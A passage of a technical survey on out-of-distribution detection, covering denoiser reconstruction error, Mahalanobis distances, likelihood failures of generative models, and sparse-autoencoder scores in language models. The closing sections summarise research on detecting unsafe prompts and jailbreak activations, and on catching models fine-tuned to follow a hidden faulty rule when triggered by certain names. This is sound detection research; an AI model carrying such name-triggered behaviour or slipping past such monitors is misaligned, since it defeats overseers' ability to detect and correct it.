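The difficulty of a source is the error that remains with an ideal denoiser trained on that source. The mismatch is the extra error on OOD inputs from using the denoiser for familiar inputs instead of the one for OOD inputs. The mismatch is never negative, but if the OOD images are much easier to denoise than the familiar ones, the difference in difficulty is negative and can outweigh the mismatch.

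Interpolation can also reverse the ranking, giving unfamiliar inputs lower error than familiar ones. Suppose half the familiar inputs are at −1 and half at +1, and an unfamiliar input is at 0. The ideal denoiser returns the average of the familiar inputs that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is. Heavy noise hides which group an input came from, so the denoiser returns roughly 0 every time. The familiar inputs then have a squared error of about 1, and the unfamiliar one has almost none. Under light noise, the denoiser moves every input to the nearer group, so the unfamiliar input correctly has the larger error. Javid and colleagues prove the same for familiar data on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar data midway between them. Averaging over noise levels, as Graham and colleagues do, can therefore mix correct rankings with reversed ones.

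DUO also measures how sensitive the denoiser is to small changes in its input. In the example, a tiny change to an input near 0 can push the output towards −1 or +1, so the denoiser is highly sensitive where its reconstruction error may be misleading. DUO shifts the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and measures how much the features in one of the network's middle layers change. It standardises this sensitivity and the reconstruction error on familiar images, then takes a weighted average of the two. The proof concerns the output of an ideal denoiser, so the choice of a middle layer is based on experiments.

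Other recent detectors drop reconstruction. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes methods that instead use the path an image takes as noise is added. Such detectors have not clearly been an improvement. Javid and colleagues compared five detectors that go beyond reconstruction error on 12 pairs of small-image data sets. Four had a lower average AUROC than Graham and colleagues' method, which reached 81.7%. The fifth, EigenScore, which measures the denoiser's uncertainty, reached 83.8%. DUO reached 89.7% and took 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 3.6 seconds for Graham and colleagues' method and 9.5 seconds for EigenScore.

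Closely related classes are still hard to tell apart, and the results depend on which dataset is the familiar one. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, DUO detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 87.6%. When the datasets were swapped, its AUROC was only 65.7%. The reconstruction method scored 61.8% and 46.2% on the same two tests.

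## Distance, likelihood and prediction error as measures of surprise

Reconstruction error measures the difference between an input and an attempted copy of it. A detector can instead compare the input with expectations based on the training data. It can measure how far the input's features lie from typical ones, how low a probability a model of the data assigns to the input, or how badly a model predicts one part of the data from another.

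These measures can disagree. Suppose a sensor on a healthy machine alternates between readings of 0 and 10. A reading of 5 has zero distance from the mean, but a good model of the data gives it a very low probability because the healthy sensor never produces it. A 10 that follows another 10 is ordinary by both distance and probability. Only its prediction error is high, because a prediction based on the previous reading would have been 0.

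### The residual inside the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance, which divides each deviation by how much the training data vary in that direction, contains a version of the principal residual. Let u₁ to u_N be the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, in order of decreasing variance, and λ₁ to λ_N the variances along them. If yᵢ = uᵢᵀ(x − μ) is the deviation from the mean μ along direction i, then

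d²(x) = [y₁²/λ₁ + … + y_D²/λ_D] + [y_{D+1}²/λ_{D+1} + … + y_N²/λ_N]

The first bracket covers the principal subspace and the second covers everything outside it. Moghaddam and Pentland used this split in 1997 to find faces in images. They had far fewer training pictures than pixels, so they could not measure the small variances reliably, and they replaced every variance in the second bracket with one average value, ρ. The second bracket then becomes the squared length of the residual divided by ρ. MaRS instead keeps a separate variance for each direction of its residual. The score of Denouden and colleagues has a similar split, adding a distance between codes to a reconstruction error.

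Suppose data have a mean of zero and variances of 100 and 0.01 in two directions, and the first direction is the principal subspace. The point (20, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 20²/100 = 4, all from within the subspace. The point (0, 1) is much closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1²/0.01 = 100, all from outside the subspace. The residual alone also ranks (0, 1) as more unusual, but it would miss (1000, 0), which has no residual and a squared Mahalanobis distance of 10,000.

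The small variances need to be accurate, however. If the second variance were really 0.04, the correct score for (0, 1) would be 25 instead of 100. Adding up many directions can also hide a departure in one of them. For familiar inputs, each direction contributes 1 on average, so the total over 1,024 features averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45 if the features are Gaussian. A departure of five standard deviations in a single direction raises the total by only about 24, which is well within its normal variation. If that direction were one of only 24 outside the principal subspace, the sum over those 24 would average 24, with a standard deviation of about 7, and the same departure would be easy to notice.

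The split is exact only if both brackets use the same covariance matrix. Lee and colleagues' detector measures variation around the class means, but ViM's principal subspace also reflects differences between classes, so ViM's residual is not simply one bracket of Lee and colleagues' distance.

### Relative and normalised distances

Lee and colleagues use the distance d from an input's features to the nearest class mean, which amounts to modelling each class as a Gaussian with its own centre and a shape that all classes share. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is −d²/2 plus a constant, so the distance is also a simple measure of likelihood. Lee and colleagues used features from early and late layers, but according to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), most later detectors use only the feature vector just before the logits.

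In 2021, Ren and others proposed a relative version for near-OOD inputs. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the distance under that Gaussian:

s_rel(x) = min_c d²(x, c) − d²_all(x)

Suppose two classes have means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with a variance of 1 in each direction. Over both classes together, the variance is 10 in the first direction and still 1 in the second. An unusual member of the second class at (3, 4) has a squared distance of 16 from its class mean, while an unfamiliar input at (0, 0), halfway between the classes, has a squared distance of only 9 from either mean. The ordinary score therefore ranks them the wrong way round. The relative scores are 16 − 16.9 = −0.9 and 9 − 0 = 9, which rank them correctly. But the second direction cancels out completely, so an input at (3, 100) also scores −0.9. The relative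 distance discards variation unrelated to the classes, which null-space and residual methods use as evidence that an input is unfamiliar.

Mahalanobis++, the normalised version, scales every feature vector to length 1 before computing the means, the covariance and the distance. Müller and Hein developed it to explain why results varied so much between networks. On NINCO, an OOD data set cleaned of images that belong to ImageNet classes, the ordinary distance had an FPR95 of 31.3% with one vision transformer but 58.2% with SwinV2-B, a more accurate classifier. If each class were a Gaussian cloud of the shared shape, its feature vectors would have nearly the same length. In SwinV2-B the lengths varied widely, both within and between classes. Inputs with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not, and many OOD images had short vectors. Scaling the vectors lowered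 SwinV2-B's FPR95 to 31.3%.

The same problem explains some failures on very simple images. A picture of a single colour produces little activity in the network, so its feature vector is short. In tests on 17 kinds of synthetic image, a method failed a test if it accepted at least 10% of the images as familiar. The ordinary distance failed 10 tests with SwinV2-B and 14 with a transformer based on CLIP. With normalisation, it passed all 17 with both networks.

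Müller and Hein then tested 44 ImageNet networks on five OOD data sets.

| Detector score | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Energy | 53.0% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 41.8% |
| Relative distance, normalised | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, normalised | 34.9% |

Normalisation improved detection with the ordinary distance on 41 of the 44 networks. The exceptions include two vision transformers whose feature lengths already matched the Gaussian model's predictions. On a ResNet-50 trained to draw images of the same class together, normalisation cut FPR95 from 95.5% to 44.5%, so the choice of scaling can matter more than the choice of detector. Unfamiliar classes that closely resemble the training classes remain difficult to detect. On SSB-hard, a near-OOD set, the normalised distance still accepted 62.0%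 of the unfamiliar images with SwinV2-B, compared with 47.8% for energy.

### House numbers with a higher likelihood than familiar photographs

A density model can be much more flexible than a set of Gaussian clouds. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, fitted one to a classifier's features and found that errors tend to occur where the features have a low probability. One can also model the raw inputs and reject any whose density p(x) is too low, an idea that dates back at least to Bishop (1994). If the model described the training images well enough, it should assign a low density to pictures of anything else.

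Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a model can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. They trained Glow, which turns images into Gaussian noise through a series of invertible steps, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They reported likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, while photographs of house numbers averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 pixel values of an image, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, which corresponds to a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high for the unfamiliar images.

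A variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the preceding ones, behaved the same way. Models trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing. Averaging five Glow models did not help, and the gap was present throughout training. But in the reverse case, a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers, as one would hope.

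Nalisnick and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the spread of the pixel values. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them. For two data sets with the same mean, they derive the approximation

difference in average log-likelihood ≈ ½ × curvature × (OOD variance − ID variance)

summed over dimensions. The curvature is how sharply the log-density bends, which is negative near a peak. If the OOD variance is smaller, both factors are negative and the OOD data get the higher likelihood. With a standard Gaussian model, for example, the curvature is −1, so data with a variance of 0.25 score 0.375 higher per dimension than data with a variance of 1. The derivation is only approximate and covers a simplified version of Glow. But it makes a prediction that they could test, and turning images greyer, which moves pixel values towards the middle, did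 raise their likelihood.

### Typicality, complexity and likelihood ratios

The single most probable outcome can still be rare. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 90 heads. Yet there are so many sequences with about 90 heads that 100 heads comes up only once in roughly 38,000 attempts. Similarly, samples from a Gaussian with many dimensions almost never lie near its peak, because nearly all the volume is further out.

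In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. If H is the average of −log p over the training data, the score for a single input is

s_typ(x) = |−log p(x) − H|

For a batch of inputs, the test averages −log p over the batch before subtracting H. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of familiar batches. But many detectors must judge one input at a time, and some unfamiliar data have normal likelihoods. When Glow was trained on faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR-10 images nearly coincided, so no test that uses only the likelihood could separate them well.

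Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, trace the problem to how complicated an image is. They started with random noise and averaged it over larger and larger blocks until only one colour remained. The likelihood rose at every step. Across many data sets, the likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 was also strongly correlated with how well an ordinary image compressor could shrink the file. They corrected for this by subtracting the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension:

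S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where the first term is also in bits per dimension. A simple image now counts as familiar only if the trained model encodes it more efficiently than the general-purpose compressor does. The table gives AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Data compared with the training images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
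| House numbers | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 93.1% | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 | 56.4% | 61.8% | 50.6% | 51.4% |

The correction works very well on house numbers but much less well on varied photographs. The last row also makes Glow's 73.6% on CIFAR-100 less impressive. Serrà and colleagues used the training images as the familiar images in each comparison, and the corrected score separated them from new images of the same ten classes with an AUROC of 61.8%. Some of the apparent detection of unfamiliar classes therefore comes from the difference between training images and new ones.

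Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blame the background. Most pixels in a picture of a digit are black, and a model trained on clothing, which also appears on black, predicts them easily. They train a second model p₀ on copies of the training data in which a fraction of the values, usually 10% to 20%, have changed at random. The changes destroy the shapes but leave general statistics such as the amount of black. The familiarity score is

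LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels out. This raised the AUROC from 8.9% to 99.4% for distinguishing digits from clothing, and from 9.5% to 93% for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

Ren and colleagues also built a more realistic test from bacterial DNA. The familiar sequences came from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the unfamiliar ones from 60 classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, which is a poor guide to whether its class is new. Using the ratio instead raised the AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5%. The Mahalanobis distance, computed on a classifier's features, reached only 52.5%. Ren and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because the new classes are too closely mixed with the known ones in the bacterial family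 tree.

Both corrections compare the trained model with a stand-in for the source of unfamiliar inputs, as *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) points out. Serrà and colleagues use a compressor as the stand-in, because a file of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. *Resultant* (2024) shows that subtracting the stand-in's log-likelihood, log p₀, widens the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs only if p₀ gives the unfamiliar ones a higher average log-likelihood than the familiar ones. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found OOD data sets on which methods that train on disturbed inputs fail. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity strongly affects diffusion models too, and proposes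 a ratio to correct for it.

### Would a perfect density model be enough?

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that better models will not make these corrections unnecessary, because a density depends on how the data are represented.

Suppose a factory makes square tiles whose sides are equally likely to have any length up to 10 centimetres. Described by side length, every tile has the same density, 0.1. Described by area, a tile with side s has a density of 0.1/(2s), which is 0.05 for a side of 1 and about 0.0056 for a side of 9. The large tile now looks nine times as unusual as the small one, though the factory and the tiles are the same. In general, if an invertible function f turns x into z = f(x), then

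p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|

where the determinant of J, the matrix of derivatives of f, measures how much f stretches space around x. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom allows almost any ranking. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, an invertible re-expression exists that gives every input a density equal to its score. In two or more dimensions, a re-expression can even swap the densities of two chosen inputs while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The typicality test has the same weakness because it also depends on the density.

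Their conclusion also depends on the principle that re-expressing an object should not change whether it is an anomaly. This is hard to dispute for classification, since a cat remains a cat in any lossless file format. For anomalies, one could object that the usual description of an image already contains useful knowledge about which differences matter, but this concedes the main point, because that knowledge comes from the choice of description and not from the density. A stronger objection is that the re-expressions in the proofs are deliberately awkward, and nobody stores photographs that way. The theorems rule out a guarantee that density works in every description, but they do not show that it does badly in the descriptions people use.

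There is practical evidence that the choice matters, though. Recomputing a Mahalanobis distance after a linear, invertible change of features leaves it the same, but nonlinear changes do not. Müller and Hein's scaling is a nonlinear change, and it lowered the average FPR95 by nearly eight points. (It also throws away the length of the features, so it is not one of the invertible changes that the theorems cover.)

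The mathematics also assumes continuous data, but digital images are lists of whole numbers. Each list has a probability instead of a density, and a one-to-one recoding does not change that probability. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge this but reply that someone still has to decide which inputs count as the same, for example by choosing how to round pixel values or split text into units. That is true, but it is a different and weaker argument. Re-expression also cannot fully explain the house-number result, because the PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues tested in 2018 assigned probabilities to discrete pixel values and made the same mistake. The biased coin fits that case better because its outcomes are also discrete.

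Finally, the argument assumes that the true density is above zero for every input. If house numbers can never come from the source of CIFAR-10, a perfect model gives them a density of zero, and no re-expression can change that. Their high likelihood would then be an error of the trained model. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding a tiny amount of random noise to the pixels makes every image possible. They are right that we can't assume strict separation in general, since some anomalies, such as a rare disease, do occur within the ordinary source. But for data sets as different as house numbers and animals, their result doesn't show that a perfect model would fail.

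The ratio of two densities does not depend on how the data are represented, because changing the representation divides both densities by the same stretching factor, which cancels. This is a reason to use the likelihood ratios of the previous section besides their results, but the difficulty is now in choosing the denominator, which requires guessing how unfamiliar inputs are distributed.

### Errors of prediction

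Prediction error needs a model that produces an expectation and a way to compare it with what actually arrives. In the 1980s, Carpenter and Grossberg built such a comparison into the neural networks of their adaptive resonance theory. In the simplest version, an input is a list of features that are on or off, and each category stores a prototype of the same form. The best candidate category sends its prototype back for comparison, and the network computes

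match = (features on in both the input and the prototype) / (features on in the input)

If the match falls below a threshold called the vigilance, a mismatch signal switches the category off and the network tries another. If no category passes, the network creates a new one, so unlike softmax, this procedure can reject every existing category. For example, if features 1, 2 and 3 are on in the input and features 1, 2 and 5 are on in the prototype, the match is 2/3, and a vigilance of 0.8 produces a mismatch. But an input with only feature 1 on matches the same prototype perfectly, so very simple inputs can pass as familiar, much as blurred images did with autoencoders.

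Language models make predictions all the time. At each position in a text, they assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The surprisal of the token that actually follows is

surprisal = −log₂ p(token | preceding tokens)

A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about 10 bits. The surprisals of a text's tokens add up to −log₂ of the text's probability, so a detector based on total or average surprisal is a likelihood detector and can fail in the same ways. For example, a page that repeats one strange phrase soon becomes easy to predict, so its average surprisal can be low even though the phrase is unfamiliar. Ren and colleagues' DNA model also predicted each letter from the ones before it, so its AUROC of 62.6% measures how well surprisal detects unfamiliar DNA.

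### Why noise is hard to predict

A large prediction error can mean that the input is unfamiliar or that nobody could have predicted it. If the outcome is partly random, the average squared error of a prediction is

average error = variance of the outcome + (prediction − average outcome)²

More training can reduce the second term but not the first. Suppose a healthy sensor reads 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time. If a fault makes the sensor always read 0.6, the error drops to 0.01. A detector that flags large errors would then accept the faulty sensor and flag the healthy one. OOD detection is meant to flag inputs from an unfamiliar source, and the healthy readings come from a familiar one, even though their exact sequence may be new.

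Noise can come from an unfamiliar source. When Serrà and colleagues tested models trained on CIFAR-10 with images of random pixels, plain likelihood separated these images perfectly from the training images. But the size of the error alone doesn't distinguish such noise from ordinary randomness in familiar data.

For text, one can subtract the entropy, which is the average surprisal implied by the model's probabilities, from the surprisal of the actual word. If a model gives 1,000 surnames equal probability, each has a surprisal of about 10 bits, but the entropy is also about 10 bits, so the difference is zero. If the model gives one word a probability of 99% and the text continues with a word at 0.1%, the surprisal is again about 10 bits, but the entropy is only about 0.1 bits. This works only as far as the probabilities are reliable, which is doubtful on the unfamiliar texts that matter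 most.

Random network distillation removes the randomness from the target instead. Burda and others introduced it in 2018 to encourage reinforcement-learning agents to explore. It uses a network f with fixed random weights and trains a second network g to reproduce f's output on familiar inputs. The detector score is

s_RND(x) = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

The output of f depends only on x, so g always has a correct answer to learn. Prediction errors therefore come from too little training on similar inputs or from the limits of g. Static on a television can still cause persistent errors, because every frame is different and g may not learn to match f on all of them.

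A linear version shows how closely this is related to the residual. Let f(x) = Ax and g(x) = Bx, and suppose training starts from B = B₀ and adjusts B by gradient descent until it fits the familiar inputs exactly. Each adjustment changes B only in directions that the training inputs span. If x⊥ is the part of x outside that span, then

g(x) − f(x) = (B₀ − A)x⊥

The score is therefore the squared length of a residual after multiplication by a random matrix, so it fails to detect distant inputs within the span, as the linear autoencoder does. Nonlinear networks need not have this limitation.

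### Comparing the three on a simulated spacecraft

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared distance, density and prediction error on the same task. A trained program landed a simulated spacecraft while the researchers introduced nine kinds of fault, from noisy sensors to engines that had the wrong effect. The prediction-error detector used several networks to predict the next state from the current state and the chosen action. It sampled many predictions and used the smallest squared error among them as its score. Sampling reduces the problem with noise, because when an outcome normally varies, one of the samples will probably be close to it.

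| Detector | What it measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average | 64.9% |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 70.5% |
| Kernel density estimate | Low density | 73.0% |
| Dynamics model | Prediction error | 87.4% |

Each detector suited certain faults. The density estimate was best when the fault moved the spacecraft into unusual states, with an AUROC of 91.9% for a jammed engine control. Prediction error was best when individual states looked normal but followed one another in the wrong way. Its AUROC was 92.7% when the researchers changed how strongly the spacecraft's state responded, but only 63.6% when the change affected just the main engine. These results come from one simple simulation with 20 faulty runs per fault, so the ranking may not hold for other systems.

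A high AUROC also did not ensure a timely alarm. Mittag and colleagues cautiously set the dynamics model's threshold at the highest score it had given to held-out healthy data. After a fault began, 334 steps remained, and the model took an average of 272 of them to raise an alarm. The Mahalanobis detector, with a less strict threshold, took 109.

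## Reconstruction error inside language models

To measure how well a detector finds unfamiliar inputs, researchers must know which inputs are new to the model. For an image classifier, they can check a photograph against the list of training classes. A large language model has no such list, and outsiders can rarely inspect its training text, which covers much of the public internet. Even texts that may seem unusual, such as a Shakespeare sonnet, a chemistry paper or a message full of typing errors, probably resemble thousands that the model has processed.

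In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on text whose contents they knew. The model, a version of GPT-2 with eight layers and 25 million parameters, was trained on 650 million tokens of TinyStories. This collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 should contain practically no typos, so a story with typos is new to the model. Each token is a single character. With ordinary tokens, a typo could also change how a word is split, and it would be unclear whether a detector had picked up the typo or the different split.

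### How a sparse autoencoder works

For each token, the model computes a list of numbers, its activations, which every layer updates in turn. In the small model the list has 512 numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rebuilds such a list x from a learned dictionary of directions:

z = ReLU(W_e x + b)

x̂ = Dz

The encoder, on the first line, computes how strongly each direction is active, and ReLU rules out negative strengths. The columns of D are the directions, each of length 1. The decoder multiplies every direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training minimises

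‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalises each active direction in proportion to its strength, so most of the M strengths are 0 for any one token. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), unlike an ordinary autoencoder, has a code several times longer than its input, but only a few of the code's entries can be active at once. Researchers use SAEs mainly to interpret language models, because many of the directions an SAE learns correspond to recognisable concepts.

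Suppose each activation has three numbers, the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and familiar activations nearly always lie along one of them. An ideal encoder rebuilds (4, 3, 0) from the third direction alone, with a strength of 5. The activation (5, 1, 0) lies between two directions, so it needs both. No combination of directions is closer to (0, 0, 5) than zero is, so the squared error is 25. An unfamiliar input can thus show up as an unusual number or choice of active directions, a large reconstruction error, or both. It can also show neither sign, as with (4000, 3000, 0), which needs only one common direction and has no error, like the distant points that a linear autoencoder rebuilds perfectly.

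Suresh and colleagues combine the two signs in one score:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σᵢ zᵢ log[(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ]

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which direction i is active. (They call F an energy score, but it is unrelated to the energy E(x) that detectors compute from logits.) The logarithm gives rare directions more weight. It is 6.9 for a direction active on one example in 1,000, 2.2 for one in ten, and 0 for one in two. In the second term, one rare direction with a high strength can therefore outweigh many common ones. This term would also flag (4000, 3000, 0), as long as the third direction is active on fewer than half of the training examples.

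### Typos in a model that had never seen any

Suresh and colleagues made text unfamiliar by putting one typo in each of a chosen share of the words. Each typo swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one from a nearby key, or changed the capitalisation. They then counted the different directions active at layer 6 over a whole story. The count rose almost in proportion to the number of typos, and it was nearly 30% higher than for clean text when every word had a typo.

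The combined score averaged 527.9 on clean stories and 568.7 on the same stories with typos in half the words, an increase of about 8%. Changes of style raised it too, to 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare.

Such differences are more useful when the scores of individual texts overlap less. The scores of texts with typos in 20% of their words overlapped considerably with those of the training stories, but the overlap nearly disappeared when 80% of the words had typos. At 80%, a threshold two standard deviations above the average for clean text flagged 99.8% of the texts with typos and 2.3% of the clean ones. A threshold at three standard deviations flagged 88.6% and 0.2%. Suresh and colleagues also compared the score with the Mahalanobis distance and the entropy of the model's predictions, and the table gives the AUROC values.

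| Detector score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 57.3% | 78.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.2% | 98.2% |
| Combined SAE score | 81.5% | 99.9% |

The SAE score is the best of the three, though only modestly better than the much simpler Mahalanobis distance. Suresh and colleagues also argue that it measures something distinct, because its correlation with each of the other scores was below 0.09 in absolute value when 20% of the words had typos. When 80% had typos, the correlation was 0.43 with entropy and 0.66 with the Mahalanobis distance, so the scores differ mainly on slight shifts.

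It is less clear how much of the result comes from reconstruction error. The first term of F is exactly 1 for an activation with the median error. If s is on the same scale as the error it divides, the second term makes up almost all of a score of 528, and the error would have to grow many times over to explain a rise of 41. Suresh and colleagues intended the two terms to be similar in size, and they report that both error and active directions increased on Shakespeare and poetry. But the averages of the combined score do not show how much each contributed.

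Another experiment tested whether the score reflects what the model has yet to learn. Suresh and colleagues sorted texts with typos into ten equal groups by score and trained a copy of the model on each group. On new text with typos, the best copy had a loss 3.2% lower than the copy trained on the lowest-scoring group. The best improvement was 1.9% when sorting by Mahalanobis distance and 0.3% when sorting by entropy. This supports the idea that the score tracks how new a text is to the model, although high-scoring texts may also be more varied, which would make them better training material regardless of novelty.

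The same method gave a weaker signal in Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 8B. With an existing SAE of 65,536 directions, clean stories averaged 771.8 and stories with typos in 80% of the words averaged 858.9, and the two groups overlapped more than in the small model. Suresh and colleagues suggest that Llama had already seen many typos in training. Yet its accuracy on a standard set of exam questions fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words had typos, so a text can cause mistakes without being new to the model. Prompts that defeat a model's refusals also produced unusual activations in Llama.

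### Ordinary text also produces large errors

A large error is a useful warning only if familiar text rarely produces one. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies the errors that SAEs make on ordinary text, using about 247,000 activations from Llama 3.1 8B and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. It leaves out the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. A detector that compares a short prompt with long documents could therefore give a wrong result because of token position alone.

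The errors are partly predictable from the activation, so they are not just random noise. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation x predicted between 70% and 95% of the variation in the squared length of the error. Another linear function predicted the error vector itself less well, accounting for 15% to 72% of the variation, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. For familiar text, then, ranking tokens by reconstruction error gives a similar order to ranking them by their position along one fixed direction in activation space.

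Larger SAEs made smaller errors, but the tokens they reconstructed poorly were mostly the same ones that smaller SAEs did. When the dictionary grew and the number of active directions stayed the same, the part of the error that no linear function could predict also stayed about the same size at the middle layers of the Gemma models. Engels and colleagues suspect that this part does not consist of directions the SAE has yet to learn, in which case a bigger dictionary will not remove it.

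Some familiar tokens are therefore consistently hard to reconstruct, as foliage is for an image autoencoder. Suresh and colleagues divide every error by the same median, which does not correct for these differences between tokens. A detector could instead predict the normal error from the activation and flag tokens whose actual error is much larger. The linear prediction might fail on unfamiliar text, but that failure could also help identify such text.

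The error also seems to contain information that surprisal does not. Engels and colleagues predicted the error's size much less accurately from surprisal, the language model's loss on each token, than from the full activation.

### Detecting unfamiliar images by their active directions

Two papers from 2026 use SAEs to detect OOD inputs to image classifiers without scoring the reconstruction error. Both use top-k SAEs, which keep only the k strongest directions and set the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active directions in advance, so that number can't indicate an unfamiliar input, which is why Suresh and colleagues avoided this type. Both papers instead compare which directions are active, and how strongly, with what is typical of the predicted class. CORE does something similar with the residual of the feature vector.

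Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train one SAE for each of several layers. For each layer, they compute the cosine similarity between the input's code and the average code of the predicted class, and they flag the input as OOD if the average similarity over the layers is low. With a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the method averaged 92.4% AUROC over eight data sets with new classes, compared with 89.4% for the Mahalanobis distance, the next-best method. Two of those data sets contain handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. On the near-OOD set SSB-hard, the method only tied with the relative Mahalanobis distance, at 72.6%. With ResNet-50, it averaged 89.6% against 89.3% for ViM, but its FPR95 was slightly worse.

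Some of the gain on the transformer comes from using several layers. When Karmacharya and colleagues gave a nearest-neighbour detector the same intermediate layers, it improved more than their own method did but still performed worse.

Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, use only the final features. They found that OOD images activate many of the same directions as the class the network assigns them to, but more weakly and more evenly. Their score takes the directions that are strongest on average for the predicted class and rescales the strengths to add up to 1, which gives proportions Pᵢ for the input and Qᵢ for the class average. The detector score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

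s(x) = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

which is zero if the proportions match and grows as they diverge. The rescaling discards the overall weakness of the activations and keeps only their unusual proportions. On ViT-B/16, this gave an average FPR95 of 41.0%, against 43.4% for the relative Mahalanobis distance, but a slightly lower AUROC, 87.3% against 87.6%. On Swin, the relative distance was better on both measures.

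### Anomalous activations in language models

Researchers studying language models often choose a set of reference prompts, treat them as normal and look for activations that differ from theirs, without asking what the model has seen in training. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) uses harmless prompts as the reference and tests whether unsafe ones stand out. To stand out, an unsafe prompt only has to differ from the reference prompts. It need not be new to the model, whose training text probably covers crime and violence at length.

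They first group the harmless prompts into clusters with similar SAE codes, because prompts within a cluster share most of their active directions. One of their detectors measures how far a new prompt's code lies from the nearest cluster's average, using only the most frequently active directions. The other adapts the SAE slightly to each cluster and uses the reconstruction error. Across six language models, the reconstruction detector's AUROC ranged from 79.4% to 91.9%. On four of the six, it was within half a percentage point of the AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance. The main exception was OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B, where reconstruction reached 91.9% and the Mahalanobis distance 84.3%. A simple classifier trained on examples of both kinds of prompt reached at least 97% on every model, so detectors trained only on normal data perform considerably worse.

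Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, had less success. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. They trained the detectors on easy questions with names from the first group, then tested whether the detectors could identify when a model was following the faulty rule on hard questions, with names absent from the detectors' training data.

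No detector worked across all models and tasks. For Llama, the average AUROC over all detectors was between 89% and 97% on five arithmetic tasks but close to chance on the others. On some of those, Llama had not learned the faulty rule, so there was no different behavior to detect. But it had learned to behave differently on questions about city populations and text sentiment, where the averages were still only 49% and 53%.

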